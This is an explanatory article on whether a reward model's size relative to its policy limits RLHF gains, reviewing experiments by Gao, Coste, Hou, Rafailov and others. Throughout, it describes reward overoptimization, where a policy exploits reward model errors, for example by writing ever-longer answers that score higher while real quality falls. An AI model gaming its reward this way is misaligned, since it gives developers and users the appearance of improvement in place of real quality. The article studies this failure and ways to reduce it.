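# Reward model size relative to policy size as a limit on RLHF gains

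## How a reward model could limit what RLHF gains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using human judgements of its answers. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it often ignores instructions or makes things up, and nobody has a formula for a good answer that could be used to correct it. RLHF instead uses a second neural network, the reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score answers. The language model being trained, called the policy, then answers many prompts, and the training algorithm shifts it towards answers that score well.

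A reward model and the policy it trains can differ in size, which is counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, so 6B means six billion of them). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used 6B reward models to train 1.3B, 6B and 175B policies for InstructGPT, an early RLHF system from OpenAI. The largest policy was nearly thirty times the size of its reward model. If a reward model that small misses important differences between a large policy's answers, it may limit how much the policy can improve, however long training continues.

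### The pipeline

RLHF usually runs in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the policy learns to imitate them, producing the SFT model. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and because, for qualities like tone or harmlessness, there is often no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

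The second stage therefore collects comparisons. Labellers see several responses to the same prompt and rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed them between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model usually starts as a language model whose final layer has made way for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns these numbers into a probability that a labeller prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

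$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, a gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of three means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the labellers' recorded choices in the dataset $D$ as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

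Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a raw reward of, say, 2.7 has no meaning until one knows what the SFT model scores on the same scale. (Some newer reward models skip the number altogether: they are language models that read two responses and name the better one.)

In the third stage the policy $\pi$ answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. The objective is

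$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. The second term is a penalty on the KL distance, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the responses that the policy now gives. It measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Suppose a policy dropped half of its former responses (by probability) and doubled the probability of the rest. Its KL distance would be $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of such movement. The price is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to wander will tend to end up wherever the scores are wrong in its favour.

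The third stage needs prompts but no human labels, so "more data" in RLHF can mean either more preference pairs, which improve the reward model, or more prompts, which only let the policy train more against the existing reward model. It is mainly the value of extra prompts that could depend on reward model size.

A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The result behaves like a slightly shifted policy, whose KL distance from the original policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Because best-of-N uses no learning algorithm, it tests fairly directly whether the reward model can pick out a good answer from the ones the policy already produces.

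### When the score stops tracking quality

The policy trains on a number called the proxy reward. The developer wants real quality, which is hard to measure, so experiments use a stand-in called the gold reward. This is the score from a reference evaluator that the policy never trains against. The evaluator can be a panel of people or a larger reward model that takes the place of the human labellers, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

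A reward model's score can diverge from the quality of the answers. In an invented example, the labelled answers all run to between 50 and 300 words, and within this range the longer answer is usually better. The reward model learns a simple rule, one extra point per 100 words. The policy starts out writing 150 words on average, and training makes its answers longer.

| Average length | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
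|---|---|---|
| 150 words (SFT model) | 0 | 0 |
| 300 words | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 450 words | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 900 words | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Up to 300 words, training improves quality. Between 300 and 450 words, the proxy reward doubles but quality stays the same. Beyond 450 words, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization. Someone watching only the proxy reward would see steady progress throughout.

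Gao and colleagues illustrate the same failure with answer length, mentioning that they had seen policies produce very long answers where short ones would have been better. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7B reward model tended to raise scores through longer outputs, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72B one.

Some reward model errors reduce the gains from RLHF without causing a decline. If a proxy reward equals true quality plus independent random error, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of any rise in proxy reward is real, and the gold reward never declines in this model. Gao and colleagues attribute declines mostly to the policy moving into territory unlike the reward model's training data, where a rule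 such as "longer is better" no longer holds. A larger reward model could therefore make the gold reward climb faster by having smaller errors, and delay its peak by learning rules that hold over a wider range of answers.

### The hypothesis

Stated so that experiments can test it, the claim that reward model size limits RLHF makes three predictions, each with the preference data and the training recipe held constant:

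1. For a given policy, a larger reward model raises the peak of the gold reward and moves it later in training.
2. For a given reward model, larger policies gain less.
3. Extra prompts and extra training steps pay only if the reward model is large enough. Under a small one they carry the policy to its plateau, or past it.

The first prediction is the weakest support for the idea that *relative* size matters, because it would also hold if larger reward models were simply better for policies of every size. The smaller gains of larger policies bear more directly on relative size. The reasoning is that a strong policy's answers are mostly decent already, and a small reward model may miss the subtle differences between them. If so, the size at which enlarging the reward model stops helping should increase as the policy grows. Testing this requires a grid of experiments that varies both sizes.

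Comparisons of reward model size need to hold the data and training recipe constant, because parameter counts mean little across different kinds of reward model. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a policy trained with a 7B reward model scored on average 6.7% higher than the same policy trained with a 72B reward model of another type. The 7B model was of a new type that compares each answer with a reference answer. This result leaves open whether a 72B model of the new type would have done better still.

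Studies also differ in whether they measure a policy's final level, meaning the quality it reaches, or its gain, meaning the improvement over its own starting point. If RLHF takes a small policy from 40 to 50 on some benchmark and a large one from 70 to 74, the large policy has the higher level but the smaller gain. The prediction about larger policies concerns gains. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) report gains in *Does RLHF Scale?*. Under a 32B reward model, the average improvement on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points as the policy grew from 9B to 200B. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) mostly report levels, as Elo ratings computed from head-to-head wins. Larger policies reached higher ratings in their runs with a 4B reward model that gives its verdict without written reasoning. The two findings do not conflict, because one concerns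 gains and the other levels. Even gains are hard to compare across policies, since a four-point improvement may be harder to achieve from 70 than from 40.

### Other explanations for the same patterns

Larger policies may also gain less from RLHF because they start out better and have less room to improve. To test whether this or the reward model is the limit, one could train the large policy on a much better signal, from either a far larger reward model or the gold evaluator itself. The reward model was the limit if the gains then increase, and the policy had little room to improve if they stay small.

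Tasks with checkable outcomes come close to this test, because success can serve as the reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), 7B policies learned faster than 1.5B and 3B ones and levelled off at higher success rates. The higher plateaus could partly reflect better starting points, but the steeper early climb suggests that the 7B policies had plenty of room to improve. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) provides stronger evidence against the headroom account. Among policies of 70 to 500 million parameters, those that started out better gained more from PPO. Reward gains above 0.2 appeared only where the SFT model had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) below 20. But these models are tiny, and the weakest may not have been fluent enough to produce sensible text for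 the reward model to score, so headroom could still limit the gains of a policy a thousand times larger.

The preference data could be the bottleneck instead. In the length example, no labelled pair contained a 900-word answer, so the comparisons couldn't show that 900 words is too many. A larger reward model might or might not have learned that in pretraining. Gao and colleagues also found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a cap on the achievable gain that depends on the number of comparisons as well as on the KL distance. Labels are also noisy, and the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A larger network has more capacity to fit these inconsistencies, which Hou and colleagues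 suggest is why a 9B reward model beat a 32B one on a benchmark of general chat.

An experiment can separate the effects of data and reward model size by varying one while holding the other fixed. If the peak rises with a larger reward model trained on the same pairs, that suggests size is the limit, whereas a peak that moves only with more or cleaner pairs suggests the limit is data. Both may well matter, since Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models generally improved faster as data grew past the 2,000-comparison threshold.

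A good reward model is also of little use if the training algorithm fails to exploit it. Best-of-N sampling helps check for this because it tests the reward model without training the policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024), moving from a 13B to a 70B reward model nearly doubled the gain from choosing the best of 16 responses, from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but raised the average score after PPO training by only 0.6. The larger reward model was clearly better at picking answers, yet most of that advantage did not carry over to the trained policy.

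When PPO falls short of best-of-N, the cause may be the reward model as well as the optimizer, because best-of-N stays close to the starting policy, where the reward model is most reliable, and PPO can move much further away. The proxy reward helps to distinguish the two causes. If the trained policy's proxy reward stays below what best-of-N achieves with the same reward model, the optimizer is failing to use the signal. If it rises well above that level but quality does not improve, the reward model is at fault. The reward model can also affect how hard optimization is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores barely differ across the policy's likely responses.

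Finally, the plateau may be a property of the benchmark. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, depends mainly on what a model learned in pretraining. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, the 9B policy scored 71.4 on MMLU before RLHF and between 69.4 and 72.2 afterwards, across two reward model sizes and two training algorithms. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13B policy directly on 14 different preference datasets. Its MMLU results all fell within one point of each other, while the best dataset improved truthfulness and instruction following by more than eight points. They also found that, with continued PPO training, scores on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to instructions, kept improving after scores on grade-school mathematics had begun to drop. Researchers can check for this problem by grading the same saved versions of the policy with several evaluators,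 at least one of which measures preference directly. If preference keeps rising while an exam score stays flat, the flat score is not evidence that the reward model is limiting gains.

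## The 2022 OpenAI experiments: reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first systematic measurements of how reward model size affects RLHF. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same data, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, and tracked how the gold reward rose and then fell. With larger reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and later, which matches the first of the three predictions. A brief test with a larger policy gave much less support to the idea that *relative* size matters.

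### A reward model in place of the labellers

Measuring such curves with human labellers would have cost too much, because the effects are small and each curve needs reliable scores at many points. Gao and colleagues therefore took the 6B reward model from InstructGPT, treated its scores as the truth, and used it both to label the training data and to grade the policy. Several later studies copied this gold-model method. The experiment had four steps:

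1. An SFT policy wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT-style prompts, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons with no noise in the labels. The researchers kept 10,000 of them as a test set.
2. The proxy reward models, all with the GPT-3 architecture, learned from the other 90,000. (Two models smaller than 3M did barely better than chance, and the researchers dropped them.)
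3. PPO trained the 1.2B policy against each proxy. The KL penalty was zero. In separate runs, best-of-N sampling chose among the starting policy's responses.
4. The proxy and gold models both scored the results at many KL distances.

Afterwards the researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means an average improvement of one standard deviation.

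One prompt in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows best-of-N sampling on this prompt with a 12M-parameter proxy reward model.

| N | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
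| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small reward model selected the right answer from ten samples, but from a hundred it selected the tornado, which it scored higher. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The last row shows that the gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

### The two fitted curves

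Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward $R$ against the square root of the KL distance, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For small changes to a policy, KL distance grows with the square of the change, so $d$ behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is also written $\beta$. In both formulas, the bracketed term is the average gain per unit of distance. $\alpha$ sets its starting level, and $\beta$ sets how fast it shrinks. It falls linearly with distance under best-of-N, but more gently under RL, where each doubling of the distance reduces it by the same amount.

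The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The evidence for the RL formula is weaker because they chose it after seeing the full curves, although a fit to the early part of a run did extrapolate to the later part. The RL formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training. A variant without this flaw, using $\log(1+d)$, extrapolated substantially worse.

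The coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with reward model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters had about the same effect. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed, with $\beta$ falling as reward models grew. For RL, one value of $\alpha$ fit every reward model, and only $\beta$ fell.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two kinds of reward model error. In their account, random errors keep $\alpha$ below the slope of the proxy reward, and errors on answers unlike the training data are mostly responsible for $\beta$. If so, enlarging the reward model in the RL runs did little to reduce the random errors but made its scores more reliable on unfamiliar answers. When a reader of their online summary questioned this division, however, they replied that some of the random error separates cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

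### How a larger reward model delays the peak

The location of the peak under RL follows from the formula in a few lines. The slope of the gold reward is

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$$

At the peak the slope is zero, which gives

$$\log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

Putting this value of $\log d^*$ back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

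$$R^* = d^*\big(\alpha - (\alpha - \beta)\big) = \beta d^*$$

The KL distance at the peak is $(d^*)^2$. Because $\beta$ is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest decrease in $\beta$ moves the peak to a much larger KL distance. The following example uses invented numbers for two reward models. Both have $\alpha = 1$, and the larger one has the smaller $\beta$.

| KL distance (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward, smaller reward model ($\beta = 0.5$) | Gold reward, larger reward model ($\beta = 0.4$) |
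|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | **1.36** (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.12 | **1.79** (peak) |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

A larger reward model delays the peak. With the smaller one, gold reward peaks at 1.36 near 7.4 nats, so training should stop there. With the larger one, gold reward keeps rising until about 20.1 nats, where it reaches 1.79. By then, the policy trained with the smaller reward model has lost part of its gain, and at 54.6 nats its gold reward is back where it started.

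The two curves coincide at 1 nat and separate only afterwards, so someone who compared the two reward models in short training runs could easily conclude that size makes no difference. Reward model size matters most to developers who plan long training runs.

Without a penalty, KL distance in these experiments grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In the invented example, moving the peak from $d = 2.72$ to $d = 4.48$ would allow about 65% more steps, provided that both reward models move the policy at the same speed. The speeds may differ, however. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) doubled their PPO runs from 3,000 to 6,000 steps for their largest reward model because the policy improved more slowly under it.

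The formula also implies that the peak is rather flat. If $u$ is the distance travelled as a fraction of $d^*$, then

$$\frac{R}{R^*} = u\,(1 - \log u)$$

whatever the coefficients. Stopping at half the ideal KL distance costs about 5% of the peak gain, and overshooting to twice the ideal costs about 8%. On a noisy benchmark, this whole stretch would look like a plateau, even though the gold reward is rising in the first part of it and falling in the second. Going to four times the ideal costs 39%.

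Best-of-N has a simpler peak, at $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with height $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. Its KL distances can't be compared with those of RL, because PPO moved the policy much further for the same improvement, probably because some of the movement in any training run doesn't affect quality. When the results were plotted against the proxy score instead of KL distance, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached the higher peak.

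Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model, and found that adding the penalty did not raise the peak gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result is sensitive to the training settings.

In the main experiment, the reward models ranged from one four-hundredth of the policy's size to two and a half times its size, and the coefficients followed a smooth trend over the whole range. Nothing distinctive seems to happen when the reward model becomes as large as the policy. The experiment therefore supports the view that larger reward models are better, but it does not identify any particular ratio of reward model size to policy size as important.

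### A larger policy under the same reward model

A proper test of relative size also requires varying the size of the policy. Gao and colleagues did this to a limited extent, comparing a 6B policy with the 1.2B one under a 12M reward model. They repeated the comparison under a 3B reward model and saw similar results.

The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2B policy and gained less, most visibly under best-of-N. This agrees with the second prediction, that larger policies gain less from a given reward model. But both policies reached their peak at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. The gap measures how far a policy has exploited the reward model's errors, so the larger policy was apparently no better at exploiting them. Its KL distance was also lower after the same number of steps.

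These results fit poorly with the relative-size hypothesis. If a 12M reward model were too crude for a 6B policy's answers, the larger policy should run into its errors sooner, and so peak earlier with a wider gap, but it did not. Nor did a reward model 250 times as large help the 6B policy catch up in gains, as the hypothesis would predict.

Headroom explains the pattern more easily, since the 6B policy began with better answers. In the RL formula, the position of the peak depends only on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, and its height is $\beta d^*$. If the formula holds for both policies, a lower peak in the same place means that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both smaller by the same proportion, which scales down the whole curve's height. A policy whose answers differ less in quality would produce such a curve, since choosing among them would bring less improvement. Enlarging the reward model, by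 contrast, lowers $\beta$ alone and so moves the peak.

Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation of their own, which starts from earlier work that treats RLHF as a form of Bayesian inference. Write $\lambda$ for the KL penalty coefficient, to keep it apart from the $\beta$ of the fitted curves. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

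The starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ acts as a prior belief about what a good answer looks like, and the reward model supplies the evidence that updates it. Policy size affects only the prior. A larger policy imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, so it starts from a better point, but the reward model is the same and its errors distort the update to the same extent. The runs had no KL penalty, so this argument depends on the finding that a penalty is equivalent to early stopping, which is one of the study's less secure results.

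This explanation is compatible with headroom and arguably a version of it. Neither has had a decisive test, because the researchers did not train the 6B policy directly on the gold model. Even the 3B reward model was half the size of the 6B policy, so both proxies may have been too small for it.

In their online summary, Gao and colleagues describe the policy-size result as "very preliminary evidence", and it rests on just two policies.

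### Reward model size against preference data

All the results so far come from reward models trained on 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data, and for best-of-N they tried every combination of data size and reward model size. More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons.

A follow-up experiment showed that the reward models trained on small datasets had too few distinct comparisons, rather than too few training steps. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on the test set was still 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684 and did not change the gold reward. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as those four passes, lowered it to 0.655 and substantially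 improved the gold reward.

Larger reward models did not need much less preference data than small ones to cross this threshold. This surprised the researchers, who noted that it contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be a quirk of the setup. If the result is right, a larger reward model brings almost no benefit until the developer has enough preference data.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached it through more parameters or more data. If so, size would matter only as one way to make a reward model more accurate. A small reward model trained on enough extra comparisons could match a large one, and its size relative to the policy's would not matter in itself.

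The researchers found only weak evidence for this, and it comes from best-of-1,000 sampling, which stays within about 6 nats of the starting policy. The test comparisons also used responses from a policy that had not yet been optimized against the proxy. The loss on those responses doesn't measure how a reward model behaves on the unfamiliar answers that appear later in RL, where a larger reward model seems to have its main advantage. The researchers also didn't find a simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data, a gap that Aouad and colleagues tried to fill in 2026 with a law for preference data.

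### Retraining the reward model as another way to postpone the peak

Besides enlarging the reward model, a developer can postpone the peak by pausing training, collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers, and training a fresh reward model on them before continuing. This trains the reward model on the kind of answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate how much this should help.

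Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Assume also that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes $(d/k)\big(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k)\big)$, and the total is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With $k$ rounds, the gain is $\beta d \log k$ larger than with one. Both $d^*$ and $R^*$ become $k$ times as large, by the same derivation as earlier. In the invented example with $\beta = 0.5$, a second round would double the peak from 1.36 to 2.72 and move it from 7.4 to 29.6 nats. That is a bigger improvement than the larger reward model gave. The extra term does not change $\alpha$, so retraining does not reduce the random errors.

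The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that gains grow without limit as rounds are added, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds with a 410M policy, reward models of 70M and 160M parameters, and a 7B gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvements tailed off after about three rounds, whereas under the formula every round contributes an equal share of the total gain.

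The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the SFT model each time. The distances then do not accumulate across rounds, and the benefit comes from a reward model with more and better-placed data. Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what the formula describes, but it worked badly, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is not quite a fair test of the formula, because each round lasted 6,000 PPO steps and could run well past its peak, after which the policy was hard to repair.

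The 160M reward model consistently did better than the 70M one in these experiments, so retraining did not remove the advantage of size. However, a comparison of two such small models can't show how long that advantage would last.

### How far the results carry over

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with public models and saw the same general pattern. Their policy had 1.4B parameters, their gold model 7B, and their proxies 7M, 44M and 1.3B. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. With these noisy labels, larger reward models still led to a higher final gold reward.

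Coste and colleagues then trained five copies of each reward model from different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores as the policy's reward. This improved the results even with the 1.3B reward model, so a single reward model nearly as large as the policy was still not safe to optimize against. A developer who can't afford a larger reward model may also get some of the same protection from several small ones.

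In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues point out that the gold-model method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A 3B proxy and a 6B gold model with the same architecture and similar pretraining are likely to share some mistakes, which the policy can exploit without losing gold reward. Part of the apparent advantage of the largest reward models could therefore come from their resemblance to the gold model. Human labellers would not share those mistakes to the same degree, so the true benefit of size may be smaller than it appears in the curves.

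The method also ignores the difference between what labellers choose and what they want, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. All the models are small by later standards, and the largest policy had 6B parameters. PPO ran mostly with default settings. A 3M reward model is far smaller than anything a developer would use, yet much of the evidence for the trend comes from the lower end of the range.

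### When the policy is its own reward model

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It rearranges the equation for the optimal policy so that the reward stands alone:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy. The policy in effect contains an implicit reward model, and the ratio of reward model size to policy size is always one.

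Overoptimization can occur even without a reward model smaller than the policy, since it also appears in DPO, which trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged the policies' summaries against reference summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. When the KL constraint was loose, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

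The 1B model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to it and showed little or none under IPO. In the OpenAI experiments, by contrast, a larger policy with an unchanged reward model overoptimized just as much as a smaller one. The two results would be consistent if greater reward model capacity reduces overoptimization, since in DPO that capacity grows with the policy. But the comparison is loose, because the two studies differ in tasks, training methods and measures of quality.

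Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well a summary's length alone predicted its implicit reward, and found a much stronger link for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. This is some direct evidence that small reward models rely on simple rules, which then fail outside the range of the training data.

The RL formula from 2022 fitted the GPT-4 win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the RL formula. So the rise and fall seems to be general, but the logarithm in the RL formula, which the exponential movement of the peak depends on, is less certain.

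DPO has another weakness that a larger model alone would not fix. The comparisons cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and many different policies can fit them equally well. Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three possible answers, where labellers prefer the first answer to the second in one comparison and the second to the first in another. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two answers minimizes the loss, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which no labeller saw.

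## The 2024 Tsinghua and Zhipu experiments: larger policies under a fixed reward model

The largest policy in the OpenAI experiments had 6 billion parameters. In 2024, Hou and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained policies with up to about 200 billion. As in the brief 2022 test with a 6B policy, larger policies gained less under a fixed reward model. Gains shrank with policy size even when the reward model also had about 200 billion parameters, which counts against the idea that the ratio of the two sizes sets the limit.

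### Models, rewards and benchmarks

The experiments used GLM, Zhipu's family of language models, at 9B, about 32B and about 200B parameters. Hou and colleagues had no gold reward model and measured quality on public benchmarks instead. Four of these test reasoning: MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). A benchmark with fixed answers can't share the reward model's mistakes, as a gold model can, but it covers only some of the qualities the reward model scores.

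Each reward model learned two tasks at once. About 40% of the data was general chat, where the model learned from preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The rest was mathematics and code in equal parts, where it learned to predict whether an answer was correct. If $p$ is the predicted probability and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss for these tasks is

$$L = -\big[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\big]$$

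During RLHF, the reward model therefore scored mathematics solutions without an answer key. It had to find errors on its own, which a larger reward model would probably do better.

The policy wrote $N$ responses to each prompt, with $N$ between 1 and 16, and the researchers rescaled the scores within each group:

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

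After this step, a response's reward depends only on how it compares with other responses to the same prompt. With two responses, the rescaled rewards are always +1 and −1, whether the reward model scored them far apart or almost the same.

Most runs used PPO, which trains an extra network to predict the reward. Others used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces that network with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. GRPO moved the policy further from the SFT model and made its responses longer, but the two algorithms reached similar benchmark scores.

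### A larger reward model for a 9B policy

Before RLHF, the 9B policy averaged 50.7 across the four reasoning benchmarks and MMLU. Hou and colleagues trained it with a 9B and a 32B reward model, both trained on the same data.

| Training | Average with 9B reward model | Average with 32B reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 responses | 52.3 | 53.5 | 1.2 |
| PPO, 16 responses | 53.0 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
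| GRPO, 4 responses | 52.0 | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 53.1 | 53.9 | 0.8 |

The larger reward model was better in every row, but its advantage roughly halved when the policy generated 16 responses instead of 4. With PPO, the extra responses added 0.7 points under the 9B reward model and only 0.1 under the 32B one. Perhaps using more responses averages out a small reward model's random errors, which partly makes up for its size. Or perhaps something other than reward model size limited scores to somewhere near 54, and the policy was approaching that limit under both reward models.

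MMLU accounts for about a third of the narrowing under PPO. Without it, the larger reward model's advantage falls from 1.6 to 1.1 points.

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The 32B reward model gave better results in all sixteen reasoning comparisons (four benchmarks in each of four training settings), though sometimes by as little as 0.1 points. But the scores have no error bars, and a score near 30% on a test with a few hundred questions, such as GPQA, has a standard error of at least two points. A change from 1.2 to 0.6 in an average of five such scores could easily be due to chance.

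The advantage was also consistent only with more than two responses per prompt. The rescaling may be part of the reason, because with two responses it reduces the reward to a ranking and discards any information from a better reward model about how far apart they are. For most tasks, the largest improvement came with the increase from one response to four, and Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight as the efficient choice.

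The 9B reward model was already as large as the policy, and one about three and a half times larger still helped. Enlarging the reward model can therefore keep helping after it matches the policy in size, which agrees with the smooth trend in the OpenAI results.

### MMLU and general chat

MMLU tests knowledge from pretraining, which RLHF could do little to improve but could damage. Policies trained with the larger reward model did worse on it in three of the four settings. The biggest drop came with PPO and 16 responses, where the policy lost 2.0 points under the 32B reward model and 0.3 under the 9B one.

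The smaller reward model had a clear advantage on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark in which a language model grades open-ended answers. This is stronger evidence against the view that larger reward models are better, because AlignBench comes closer to measuring what RLHF is meant to improve. Hou and colleagues left out its mathematics and reasoning questions to focus on general preferences. Scores also dropped significantly when the policy generated 16 responses per prompt.

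Hou and colleagues guessed that the larger reward model overfitted noisy labels, but they did not test this. They could have cleaned the labels or added more noise and checked whether the ranking changed. Larger reward models still gave better policies in the noisy-label experiments by Coste and colleagues, although the largest reward model had only 1.3B parameters.

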